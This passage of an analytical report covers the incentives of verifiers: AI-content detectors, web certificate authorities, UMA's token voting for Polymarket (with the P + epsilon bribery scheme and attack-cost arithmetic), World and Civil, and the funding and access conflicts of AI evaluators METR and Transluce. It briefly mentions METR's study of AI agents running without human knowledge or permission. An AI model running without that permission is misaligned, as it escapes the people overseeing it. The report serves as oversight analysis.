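AI developers also check for their own output. Some, including Google with its SynthID system, mark the images their models generate with a watermark that software can detect but people cannot see. Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required companies that make generative AI tools to offer the public a detector for content from those tools. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) names Meta and TikTok among the companies that introduced detectors in the preceding months.

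Developers have a practical reason to check for content made by their own tools, because they know what pattern to look for. But the developer pays for the check, carries it out and may be embarrassed by the result. If its detector misses a harmful fake, the company is less likely to be blamed for making it. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them. These results could be due to poor technology as easily as to a lack of motivation.

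Google's chatbot Gemini did better in a small trial by NewsGuard. It recognised Gemini images in all five tests, even with their watermarks removed. But a negative result from Google's tool means only that Google's models probably did not make the image, so a journalist may have to try several companies' detectors and still not know whether the picture is real.

### How browser makers police web certificates

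C2PA (2025) compares its chain of trust to older systems, including the one that secures the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate linking the site's address to a key. The website's owner chooses the certificate authority and usually pays it, while visitors pay nothing. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, each decide which authorities their software trusts.

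Most visitors never learn which certificate authority a site uses, and browsers treat all the authorities they trust alike, so a website owner has little reason to pay extra for a strict one. An attacker needs to get past only the weakest trusted authority, since any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site.

In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for weeks without warning browser makers. Once the false certificate came to light, browser makers quickly removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

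Symantec was far larger. In 2017 Google accused it of improperly issuing at least 30,000 certificates, a figure Symantec disputed, and of failing to supervise its partners. Withdrawing trust all at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Google's Chrome browser did it in stages, finishing in October 2018. The penalty was serious, but the delay gave Symantec time to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about 950 million dollars in cash and a stake in DigiCert.

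Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates, although there was no known attack. Google announced the change for Chrome in June 2024, citing years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, and Mozilla followed. Entrust's existing certificates continued to work, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo.

In the inequality, V is small because most customers are worth little to a certificate authority, and R is very large because an authority that browsers no longer trust has almost nothing to sell. Browser makers have also raised d. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where anybody can look for mistakes. Outside researchers catch even technical breaches. TrustList's *Taiwan's TWCA reissues certificates after a serial-number finding* describes an authority whose serial numbers contained about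 24 random bits instead of the required 64. TWCA's customers then had to install new certificates, so they shared the consequences of the mistake, as Nikon's customers had.

Browser makers do not depend on certificate fees, and they have their own users to protect. They are not entirely neutral, though. Google runs both Chrome and a certificate authority, so it can make Chrome stop trusting a competitor's certificates. The public logs and open discussion of each case make it harder to do that without a good reason.

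Let's Encrypt issues website certificates for free, so no website can threaten to take its fees elsewhere. A non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group, has run it since 2015 with money from sponsors and donors. Its software automatically checks that an applicant controls a web address before issuing a certificate. The sponsors have included Mozilla and Google, which also decide whether their browsers accept its certificates, but both want more of the web to be secure and gain little from a false certificate.

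An issuer that gives certificates away for free can still be tempted to be lenient. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had affected about 3 million of its certificates. Industry rules required it to revoke them within days, but it revoked only about 1.7 million by the deadline. It left most of the rest in place for a time because revoking them would have disrupted websites and their visitors.

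### What C2PA lacks

C2PA has some of the same tools. It can refuse a certificate authority or a product, and its agreements with them provide for settling disputes. Issuing a certificate also involves less judgement than rating a bond, so an authority has fewer ways to favor a customer. No published evidence shows that an authority has improperly approved a C2PA signer to keep the signer's business. Nikon revoked its own certificates, so that case does not show whether C2PA would act against a reluctant member.

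On the web, any one of four large gatekeepers can act alone against a certificate authority. Approved C2PA viewers must all consult one official list. The committee that governs this list is made up mostly of makers of signing products, and it would need broad agreement to remove an important authority or a member's product.

Losing trust also harms a C2PA signer less than it harms a website. If a website's certificate fails, the browser shows a full-page warning and visitors leave. A photo without valid credentials looks like nearly every other photo in a social media feed. This harm will stay small until platforms show which photos have valid credentials or picture buyers insist on them.

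Requiring content credentials would create a different risk. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her foreign distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the provenance data in the file could reveal who she is.

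## Verification paid for with tokens

Some crypto projects issue tokens, which are tradable digital units, and let the holders do the checking. Anybody can therefore buy a vote, whereas companies join C2PA's steering committee by invitation. The best-documented example is UMA, which settles disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. A share in the winning answer pays one dollar and a share in the losing answer pays nothing, so a false ruling moves money from bettors who were right to those who were wrong. Polymarket moved to UMA in 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

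### From proposal to vote

Once the outcome of a bet seems clear, somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically 750 dollars. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong has between two hours and two days to dispute it by putting down an equal deposit. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward. A successful disputer gets part of the proposer's deposit. On Polymarket, a question usually goes to UMA's token holders only after a second dispute.

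To vote, holders must stake their tokens, which means locking them up. According to UMA's documentation, they have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. An answer wins if holders of at least 65 per cent of all staked tokens vote for it. UMA's *DVM 2.0* adds that, when the current system began in 2023, holders also had to vote with at least 5 million tokens in total. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round.

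Stakers who vote with the minority, or don't vote, lose a small part of their stake to the majority. In 2023 UMA set this penalty at 0.1 per cent per vote. All stakers also receive newly issued tokens, however they vote. The bettors therefore do not pay the voters directly. Much of the cost falls on people who hold UMA tokens without staking them, because each new token reduces their share of the total.

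### Voting with the expected majority

UMA has no separate record of the right answers, so it rewards voters for agreeing with each other. Suppose a voter with 100,000 staked tokens is sure the correct answer is No but expects Yes to win. Voting No would cost 100 tokens, while voting Yes would earn a share of other voters' penalties.

The system works when voters expect each other to vote for the truth. The truth is often the easiest answer for strangers to settle on without talking. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point. But if voters expect others to vote for a false answer, the same rewards give them a reason to vote for it too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large token holders visibly back a different answer. Secret voting makes copying harder, but a large holder can still announce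 its vote in advance.

The penalty is also small compared with many bets. A voter whose tokens are worth 100,000 dollars loses 100 dollars by voting against the majority. If that voter has 10,000 dollars at stake on the result, the penalty gives them little reason to vote against their own bet.

### When an attack pays

UMA's main protection is the value of its token. If people stop trusting its rulings, the token should lose value, and attackers must wait a week to withdraw their stake. Let G be the profit from a false result, C the cost of gaining enough votes, and L the loss in value of the attacker's tokens. An attack pays when

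G > C + L

In an example with invented numbers, voters have staked 30 million tokens worth 1 dollar each, and an attacker buys 65 per cent of them, or 19.5 million. The purchase drives up the price, so the attacker pays 3 million dollars more than the tokens were worth. After the false ruling, the price falls to 60 cents before the attacker can sell, and the attacker loses another 7.8 million dollars. The attack therefore costs 10.8 million dollars and is profitable only if the attacker makes more than that from the bet.

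An attack on the vote becomes much cheaper if other voters follow a large holder. Someone who already owns 5 million tokens worth a dollar each, and persuades enough others that the false answer will win, doesn't need to buy any more. If the token's price then falls by 40 per cent, the attacker loses 2 million dollars. If it falls by only 5 per cent, the loss is 250,000 dollars. *SoK* adds that a successful attack may lower the token's price and so make the next attack cheaper.

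In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the possible gain from controlling the vote with the value of the stake needed to control it, for 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. The gain was larger in 24, about 0.8 per cent. They counted all the money tied up in each market as the gain, which is more than an attacker could normally win. However, an attacker would not normally lose the whole stake either, so some of the other markets may also have been worth attacking.

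Liu and colleagues also point out that the fall in the token's price is unrelated to what an attacker gains from a particular bet and does not compensate the bettors who lost.

### A bribe that need never be paid

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to capture such a vote for almost nothing. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. In the basic version, each voter who agrees with the majority earns a reward, P, and everyone else earns nothing. The attacker promises P plus a little extra (epsilon) to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

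Suppose the true answer is No, the normal reward is 100 dollars, and the attacker adds 1 dollar. A voter then faces these payments:

| | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote No (true) | 100 dollars | 0 |
| Vote Yes (false) | 101 dollars, from the attacker | 100 dollars |

A voter earns more by voting Yes, however the others vote. If everyone reasons this way, Yes wins and the attacker pays nothing, because the bribe is due only if Yes loses. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the attacker compensates them if it fails.

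The attacker has to make the promise believable, for example by locking the money in a program on a blockchain. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can vote Yes and still lose, so locking up 50,500 dollars would be enough. The attacker gets it all back if the attack works.

Buterin prefers a remedy from the economist Paul Sztorc, in which voters put down large deposits and the minority loses more the closer the vote is. In a near tie the minority would lose everything, so the bribe would have to exceed the whole deposit. Under UMA's penalty at launch, a voter with 100,000 dollars staked would lose only 100, so a briber would need to promise just slightly more than that, plus the reward the voter would miss.

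A corrupt ruling could also lower the value of UMA voters' tokens, a loss the table leaves out. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers this a reasonable protection and argues that even the basic scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery. It deters small holders least, because they cannot save the token's price on their own and may as well take the bribe. A holder with a fifth of the votes has more to lose and a better chance of stopping the attack. Concentrated ownership therefore makes this kind of bribery harder, even though it makes collusion easier.

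The security firm OpenZeppelin (2022) reviewed a related UMA product and warned against disregarding the possibility that token holders could be bribed. Nobody appears to have documented a P + epsilon attack on UMA. Buterin himself noted that Bitcoin-style mining has a similar weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are not purely selfish.

### The Ukrainian minerals market

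In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about 7 million dollars on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments were still negotiating when somebody proposed Yes as the answer. Others challenged it, but UMA's voters upheld it. The two countries signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

Suspicion fell on a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was one of the five largest stakers. If the minimum of 5 million votes still applied, this wallet supplied at most about a quarter of the votes cast, so other holders must have voted Yes too. They may have coordinated, followed what they thought was the majority, or misjudged the question.

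There is little evidence that this was an attack for profit. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that any participant had made a large sum, despite its headline. The ruling was still wrong, and people who had bet correctly lost their money. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but refused refunds.

### Zelensky's suit

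In a much larger market, people bet on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading at more than 200 million dollars. Late in June, Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news organisations called it a suit. Some bettors disagreed, because he wore no tie and the pieces did not seem to match.

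The first result was Yes, but after further disputes UMA's voters settled on No. Losing bettors accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which UMA co-founder Hart Lambur denied. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Voters trying to guess the majority and voters who wanted to be consistent could both have used that ruling as a guide.

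Everyone had seen the clothes, so nobody could have proved the voters wrong by checking the facts. Liu and colleagues exclude such markets from their analysis because a penalty for voting against the truth makes sense only if there is one correct answer. Clearer wording would have helped more than a better voting system. The problem has continued. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reports a dispute in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace.

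### Who votes, and what they have bet

A few wallets can decide most disputes. *SoK* found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes and the top 13 more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a ruling on their own. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine anonymous wallets appear to have significant influence over the results. These figures don't show how many people are in control, because one person can own several wallets and one wallet can vote for a pool of people.

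Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. The Defiant reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts in May 2026, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 markets settled by UMA votes over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had live bets, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets.

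That pattern does not prove that the bets changed the votes, because someone who thinks the answer is Yes will both bet on Yes and vote Yes. A better test would compare these voters with similar token holders who had no bet, and count the rulings that would have gone the other way without the bettors' votes. The figures may also be too low, because a voter can bet from a separate wallet that nobody has linked to their voting wallet.

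American film raters must have no other ties to the entertainment industry. A similar rule for UMA would be hard to enforce while its voters are anonymous.

### What Polymarket and UMA changed

In August 2025 UMA's token holders voted to let only addresses on an approved list, initially 37 of them, propose answers for Polymarket. Anyone could still dispute an answer. The change was meant to reduce careless proposals, a common problem. Liu and colleagues found that, of 3,323 UMA votes they examined from before June 2026, 54 per cent ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the market was ready to settle.

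In September 2025 Polymarket began using automatic data feeds from another company, Chainlink, to settle some bets on asset prices. Nobody has to vote on these bets, but a trader can try to move the asset's price just before a bet settles. The feeds also can't settle bets that require judgment, such as whether a jacket is part of a suit.

Polymarket has also issued clarifications during disputes. Traders in one market bet on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin before the end of May 2026. Strategy sold in time but disclosed the sale after the deadline. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the voters chose No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Voters in another dispute that spring, over the release of a suicide note attributed to Jeffrey Epstein, switched from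 Yes to No after a clarification. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, a critical blog post, quotes several voters who gave the clarification as their reason.

Clarifications can make a vague question fairer, but in these cases they came after people had placed their bets. They also give Polymarket influence over a vote it presents as impartial. A clarification is an obvious signal of how others will vote, so it can decide the outcome even if Polymarket has no formal power over the voters.

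Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that traders sued over the Strategy ruling in July 2026, alleging that the process for settling bets was open to manipulation. Token holders still had the final say that October, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who puts down a deposit appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer. Voters who had backed a false answer would lose their stake, which would compensate the bettors they had harmed. In a simulation based on past disputes, rewards of $480 or less per market attracted enough voters in 99 per cent of the markets that the available stake could protect, even when checking was expensive. But the plan depends on the reviewer, whom somebody would have to choose and pay.

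### The case for UMA

Most questions never reach a vote. UMA says it settles 99.8 per cent of requests without one. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed markets among 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025, or 0.4 per cent, though some of the others were still open and could have been disputed later. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts disputes at about 1.5 per cent of proposals. The sources count different things, but by any of these measures UMA settles many routine questions cheaply.

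A low dispute rate is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because someone who has bet $50 may not want to risk a $750 deposit to correct a mistake. Small markets therefore depend on someone with more money noticing the error.

Wen and colleagues also asked AI models to settle 259 past disputes using only information available before UMA's ruling. The best model agreed with UMA about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that most rulings were reasonable readings of the evidence, although the study did not establish who was right when the model and UMA disagreed.

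Another argument is that token holders have a long-term interest in UMA's reputation. Craig, writing for the crypto news site DL News during the suit dispute, quotes a defender who says this gives them a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules. Rating agencies make the same argument; here the token's value takes the place of R in the leniency model. The argument is less convincing for a voter whose bet is worth more than the value their tokens would probably lose.

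UMA's strongest advantage is its open records. Votes and bets are both on a public blockchain, so journalists could match them. Nobody outside a rating agency can similarly check the preliminary ratings that issuers decline to buy.

### World's payments for iris scans

World, called Worldcoin until 2024, uses tokens to pay the people it checks. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's irises to confirm that they are human and have not signed up before. The person gets a digital ID and, in many countries, some of the project's tokens. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World.

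Paying people to enroll helps with coverage, since a proof of personhood is not much use until many people have one. But it attracts the people who need the money most. When World launched in Kenya in 2023, crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about 50 dollars, and the government suspended the scans within days. A year earlier, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi had reported in MIT Technology Review that recruiters for the project's trials, many of which were in poorer countries, had failed to get meaningful informed consent.

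Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying people for iris scans from 25 January 2025. Brazilian law requires consent to the use of such sensitive data to be free and informed. The ANPD argued that payment could interfere with free choice, especially for people in financial need. It was also concerned that people could not have their data deleted or fully withdraw their consent. The company appealed and lost, and in March the ANPD added a fine of 50,000 reais for each day that the company resumed the payments.

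In May 2025 Kenya's High Court also objected to the use of tokens to obtain consent, and ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. Tools for Humanity says the tokens give people a share in the network and are not payment for their data. This distinction may matter little to someone who signs up to get the tokens.

The regulators' objection would apply even if every scan were accurate. Payment can also make the IDs less reliable, because a person who signed up only for the money has little reason to keep the account. In 2023, sellers in China were offering verified accounts obtained from people in other countries. The Orb may have correctly confirmed that each original owner was a unique person, but its scan did not show who used the account later.

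### Civil's failed token sale

Civil, an American journalism project, planned to have token holders decide which newsrooms were trustworthy. A newsroom would join a public list by depositing tokens and promising to follow a code of ethics. Anyone who thought it had broken the code could challenge it with an equal deposit, and token holders would vote. A council of journalists and other experts could hear appeals.

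Civil needed people to buy the tokens before this system could work. In autumn 2018 it tried to raise between $8 million and $24 million. It sold about $1.4 million worth of tokens, roughly $1.1 million of it to ConsenSys, the blockchain company already funding it, and only about $300,000 to the public. Civil cancelled the sale and offered refunds.

Buying the tokens was complicated, and buyers had to pass a test showing that they understood them. But an easier process might not have solved the main problem, which was that readers could use the list for free and had little reason to buy a token except to vote or to hope that its price would rise. The same free-rider problem made subscriptions to bond ratings hard to sell.

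Civil opened its list in 2019 with more money from ConsenSys, and the company shut down in 2020. Some of the newsrooms it had helped start with grants, including The Colorado Sun and Block Club Chicago, kept going with support from readers and did not need Civil's token holders to vouch for them.

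## Nonprofit AI evaluators funded by donors: METR and Transluce

METR and Transluce are nonprofits that test AI models for safety and rely on donors. Unlike Civil's newsrooms, organisations that do this work have no large readership to support them. Donations mean that the two nonprofits don't have to depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, but they still need those companies' permission to see unreleased models and internal data.

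### Who pays for the tests in system cards

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report that describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, developers ran 68 per cent themselves and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

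The same outside evaluators tend to appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. A few funders would recur by chance in such a small field, but the measured concentration is significantly higher than chance would produce. A handful of funders can shape coverage without pressuring anyone, by paying for tests of the risks that worry them most.

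The study relies on voluntary disclosures. Its map omits any evaluation that developers chose to leave out of their system cards. Evaluators and funders also decide how much to reveal about the money. If a donor gives through a charity that pools donations, outsiders may see only the charity's name. The true concentration could therefore be higher or lower than the study found.

The 68 per cent is also a share of the number of evaluations, not weighted by effort or importance, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon counts as much as a review that takes two months.

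### Two sets of funding rules

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives government funding from the British AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

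In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

AI companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text used to measure model use (unrelated to the crypto tokens that UMA's voters hold). METR calls the amount significant but does not give a dollar value. It uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they save it money on everyday work.

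METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and its *Why donate?* extends the ban to gifts made at their direction. The rule used to be looser. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding.

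Transluce, another American nonprofit, still accepts donations from employees of AI companies. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, it disclosed that 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. These donations came with no conditions on how Transluce could use them, and the companies themselves gave nothing.

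Gifts from a company's employees are a safer source of funding than a contract with the company. Meta could end its American fact-checking programme with one decision, but no manager at Anthropic can cancel colleagues' donations. This protection would be weaker if the money came from a few large donors, and Transluce does not say how many there were. Employees of the same company may also react similarly to a harsh report about it, and they may all have less to give if its shares lose value.

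The 38 per cent may also understate how much of Transluce's money is tied to the developers, because the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they donated. If an engineer leaves Anthropic with valuable shares and donates a month later, the gift does not count. METR's ban does not mention former employees either.

Transluce's rules allow it to charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment. As of November 2026, it had not carried out paid evaluations. It bars staff who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems, and it refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control. When it publishes findings about a system, it must state whether it has received money from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of any of these companies.

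METR's ban is a stronger protection than Transluce's disclosure rule because it removes one source of conflict, rather than letting readers see how large it is. But a ban is easier to afford with $71 million in commitments. Transluce is more exact than METR about the money most likely to worry readers. METR's funding page names many donors but does not give the size of their gifts.

### Inside Anthropic

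In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. An evaluator that works inside a company with such access is called an embedded evaluator. Anthropic also named other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays.

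Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Embedded evaluators can study that information and report their conclusions to the public. Anthropic adds that evaluators need to be independent and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

METR began working with Anthropic's internal data in August and published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The access included training metrics,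 figures on computing power and test scores for unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Because some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it, METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

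These gaps matter because the public evidence leaves the size of the speed-up uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's team settled on about two, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. An outsider who suspects that the true figure is 1.3 can rerun some of the public calculations but cannot check the rest of the evidence.

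METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but in a study of what makes AI research faster, the most informative evidence will often be the most useful to competitors, so this justification could apply to almost any important evidence.

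Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised a related worry in September. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She considers the science of loss-of-control risk too young for talk of "verifying" or "auditing" companies' claims. An auditor can keep a client's accounts confidential because other accountants know what a proper audit involves. AI evaluators have no such settled methods, so outsiders have more need to see the evidence.

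### How access can replace money

Anthropic pays METR no fee, so it cannot threaten to cut one. It still has the other three powers of a paying client: it chose METR, decides what METR sees, and can keep some of the evidence from being published. Brinsa reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

Access can be harder to replace than money. METR can look for another donor if a foundation stops giving, but nobody else can supply Anthropic's internal data if the company stops cooperating.

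The leniency inequality from the start of the report still applies if V stands for the value of future access. Suppose the next round of access is worth 2 million dollars to a donor-funded evaluator, because of the research and donations it makes possible, and a harsh report carries a 20 per cent risk of losing it. Honesty then has an expected cost of 400,000 dollars. Suppose also that the evaluator would lose 10 million dollars in donations if people discovered it had been too lenient. If redactions hide most of the evidence, the chance of discovery may be only 2 per cent, which makes the expected cost of leniency 200,000 dollars. Publishing enough evidence to raise that chance to 5 per cent would raise the expected cost of leniency to 500,000 dollars, which is more than the expected cost of honesty.

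The figures in this example are invented, but it shows how redactions can weaken an evaluator's incentive to report honestly, as well as frustrate its readers. Still, people who join a nonprofit because they fear an AI disaster may report honestly whatever the consequences.

In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote in the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected the project. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

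Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is good practice, whatever the motive. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a regulator or customer would want to know which company controls its agents best. METR itself says that its need for access influenced what it published. None of this shows that its main conclusions were wrong, and METR stands by them.

METR also let each company leave the project without public notice until the company had approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked how the work was going could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. Bond issuers have a similar advantage when they can drop an unfavourable rating before anyone sees it. The report covers the four companies that stayed, and the public cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

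The companies could not veto that report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's terms have varied since then. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR signed off on the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

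Limited access also narrows what an evaluator can cover, so even an honest evaluator can miss a problem outside the agreed scope. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR had 10 business days to test the model and did not try to establish whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety thresholds. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. In the November assessment, METR studied records of unreleased models but did not use the models themselves, though Brinsa notes that METR had not asked to.

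### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard, which is listed on Transluce's *Governance* page. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

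In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum set out further conditions for embedded evaluators in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under the letter, evaluators should have full editorial control and should not do other significant business with frontier AI companies. Companies should bring in several evaluators and allow them to disagree in public. No payment may depend on what an evaluator finds. This last condition permits a flat fee, even though an evaluator may soften a report to win the next contract.

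The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that its question about employment covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can therefore answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

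Bak-Coleman's examples include METR's November assessment. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded that nobody worked for both METR and Anthropic. The answer was accurate, which shows that the question is too narrow. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's report, so METR had disclosed more than the checklist required. Another METR staff member had recently left OpenAI before working on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist in that report did not include the person's previous job there.

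AEF-1's rule on control also applies only to the developer under evaluation, not to its rivals. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

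American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

Better questions about jobs and shares would close several of these gaps. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access, which may influence an evaluator who has no financial conflict to declare.

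### Donors who own AI shares

Bak-Coleman objects more broadly to where the donations come from. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of oil companies if its money came from charities funded by oil investors.

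METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a test for conflicts among the staff working on an assessment. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of the conflict. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the people who fund the staff.

The argument depends on what the donors own, which is difficult to establish. Private AI companies do not have to publish a full list of their shareholders, and METR names its donors but does not list their investments. Bak-Coleman presents the links in interactive charts, which he made with extensive help from AI, and he asks readers to report mistakes. The charts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they do not measure how much of any evaluator's budget comes from people with AI shares. Transluce's figure of 38 per cent is more reliable because it comes from Transluce,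 which received the money, but it does not show what the donors still own.

What such a donor would want from an evaluator is also less obvious than what a company selling a bond wants, which is always a higher rating. An investor in Anthropic might want METR to find that the company's models are safe, but might also be pleased to read that it is improving them twice as fast as before. That second finding could attract shareholders even if it alarmed regulators. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

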